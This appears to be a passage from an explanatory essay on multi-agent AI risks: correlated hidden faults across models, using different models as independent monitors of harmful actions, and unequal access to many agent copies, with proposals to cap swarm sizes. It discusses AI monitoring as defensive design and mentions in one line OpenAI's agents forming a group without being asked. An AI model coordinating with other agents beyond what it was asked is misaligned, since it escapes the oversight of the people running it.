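Suppose each model has a 2 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and that faults in different models are independent. If all copies run one model, there is a 2 per cent chance that every copy is faulty. If the copies are divided equally between five models, the chance that all are faulty falls to about three in a billion, but the chance that at least a fifth are faulty rises to 9.6 per cent. The expected number of faulty copies is the same in both cases.

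Using several different models helps when the main danger is that everything fails at once. For example, a country's hospitals should use several models if they can manage with four-fifths of their AI systems but not with none. But when the copies of a single faulty model could cause a disaster by themselves, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, using more models makes the disaster more likely. It is then better to use only the model that people have tested most thoroughly. Real models share some faults, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of using several.

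A different model can also be a better second monitor than another copy of the first, even if it is less accurate. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, and another copy of it would miss 80 per cent of those same actions. Using both copies leaves 8 per cent undetected. Replacing the second copy with a different model that misses 30 per cent of harmful actions would leave 3 per cent undetected if the two models' errors were independent, and 5 per cent if the second model missed half of what the first missed.

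A check that doesn't use a language model may be even more independent. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method. If they all use the same language model, its errors could turn this apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends using several language models and combining them with ordinary calculations that don't involve one. In other settings, automatic software tests and human reviewers can provide this kind of check.

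### Who can run many copies

Even well-behaved copies can cause problems if only a few people can afford many of them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people have access to an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Because training is expensive, a few companies control the best models, while inference costs limit how many copies each customer can use. These advantages add to each other, since a large company can often afford both better agents and more of them.

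At $1 an hour per copy, a company that spends $10 million a year can keep about 1,140 copies running around the clock. A person who spends $20 a month can run one copy for about 40 minutes a day. This difference matters much more in direct contests, such as competing for appointments or flooding a public consultation with comments, than in work where extra copies soon add little. If a group's influence is proportional to the number of its agents, a group with 1,000 agents will have 99 per cent of the influence against an opponent with ten.

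Cheap agents could also reduce inequality. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could fill in forms, claim benefits and compare prices for people who can't afford professional help. One adequate agent is enough for many such tasks, so falling inference costs may help poorer users more than a ban on large groups of agents would. But supervising many agents also takes effort, and large organisations have more staff to do it. Axios' *The bot population bomb* described running swarms as "expensive and exhausting" in February 2026.

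Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. A limit would narrow the gap between rich and poor users and make an incident like the one at Hugging Face less likely. But it would prohibit efforts like the 10,000-agent project that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It would also be hard to enforce, since a user could split a swarm across several accounts, and OpenAI's agents formed a group without anyone asking them to. Rules on which agents can communicate and what they can do together without approval would address the danger more directly than a limit on their number.
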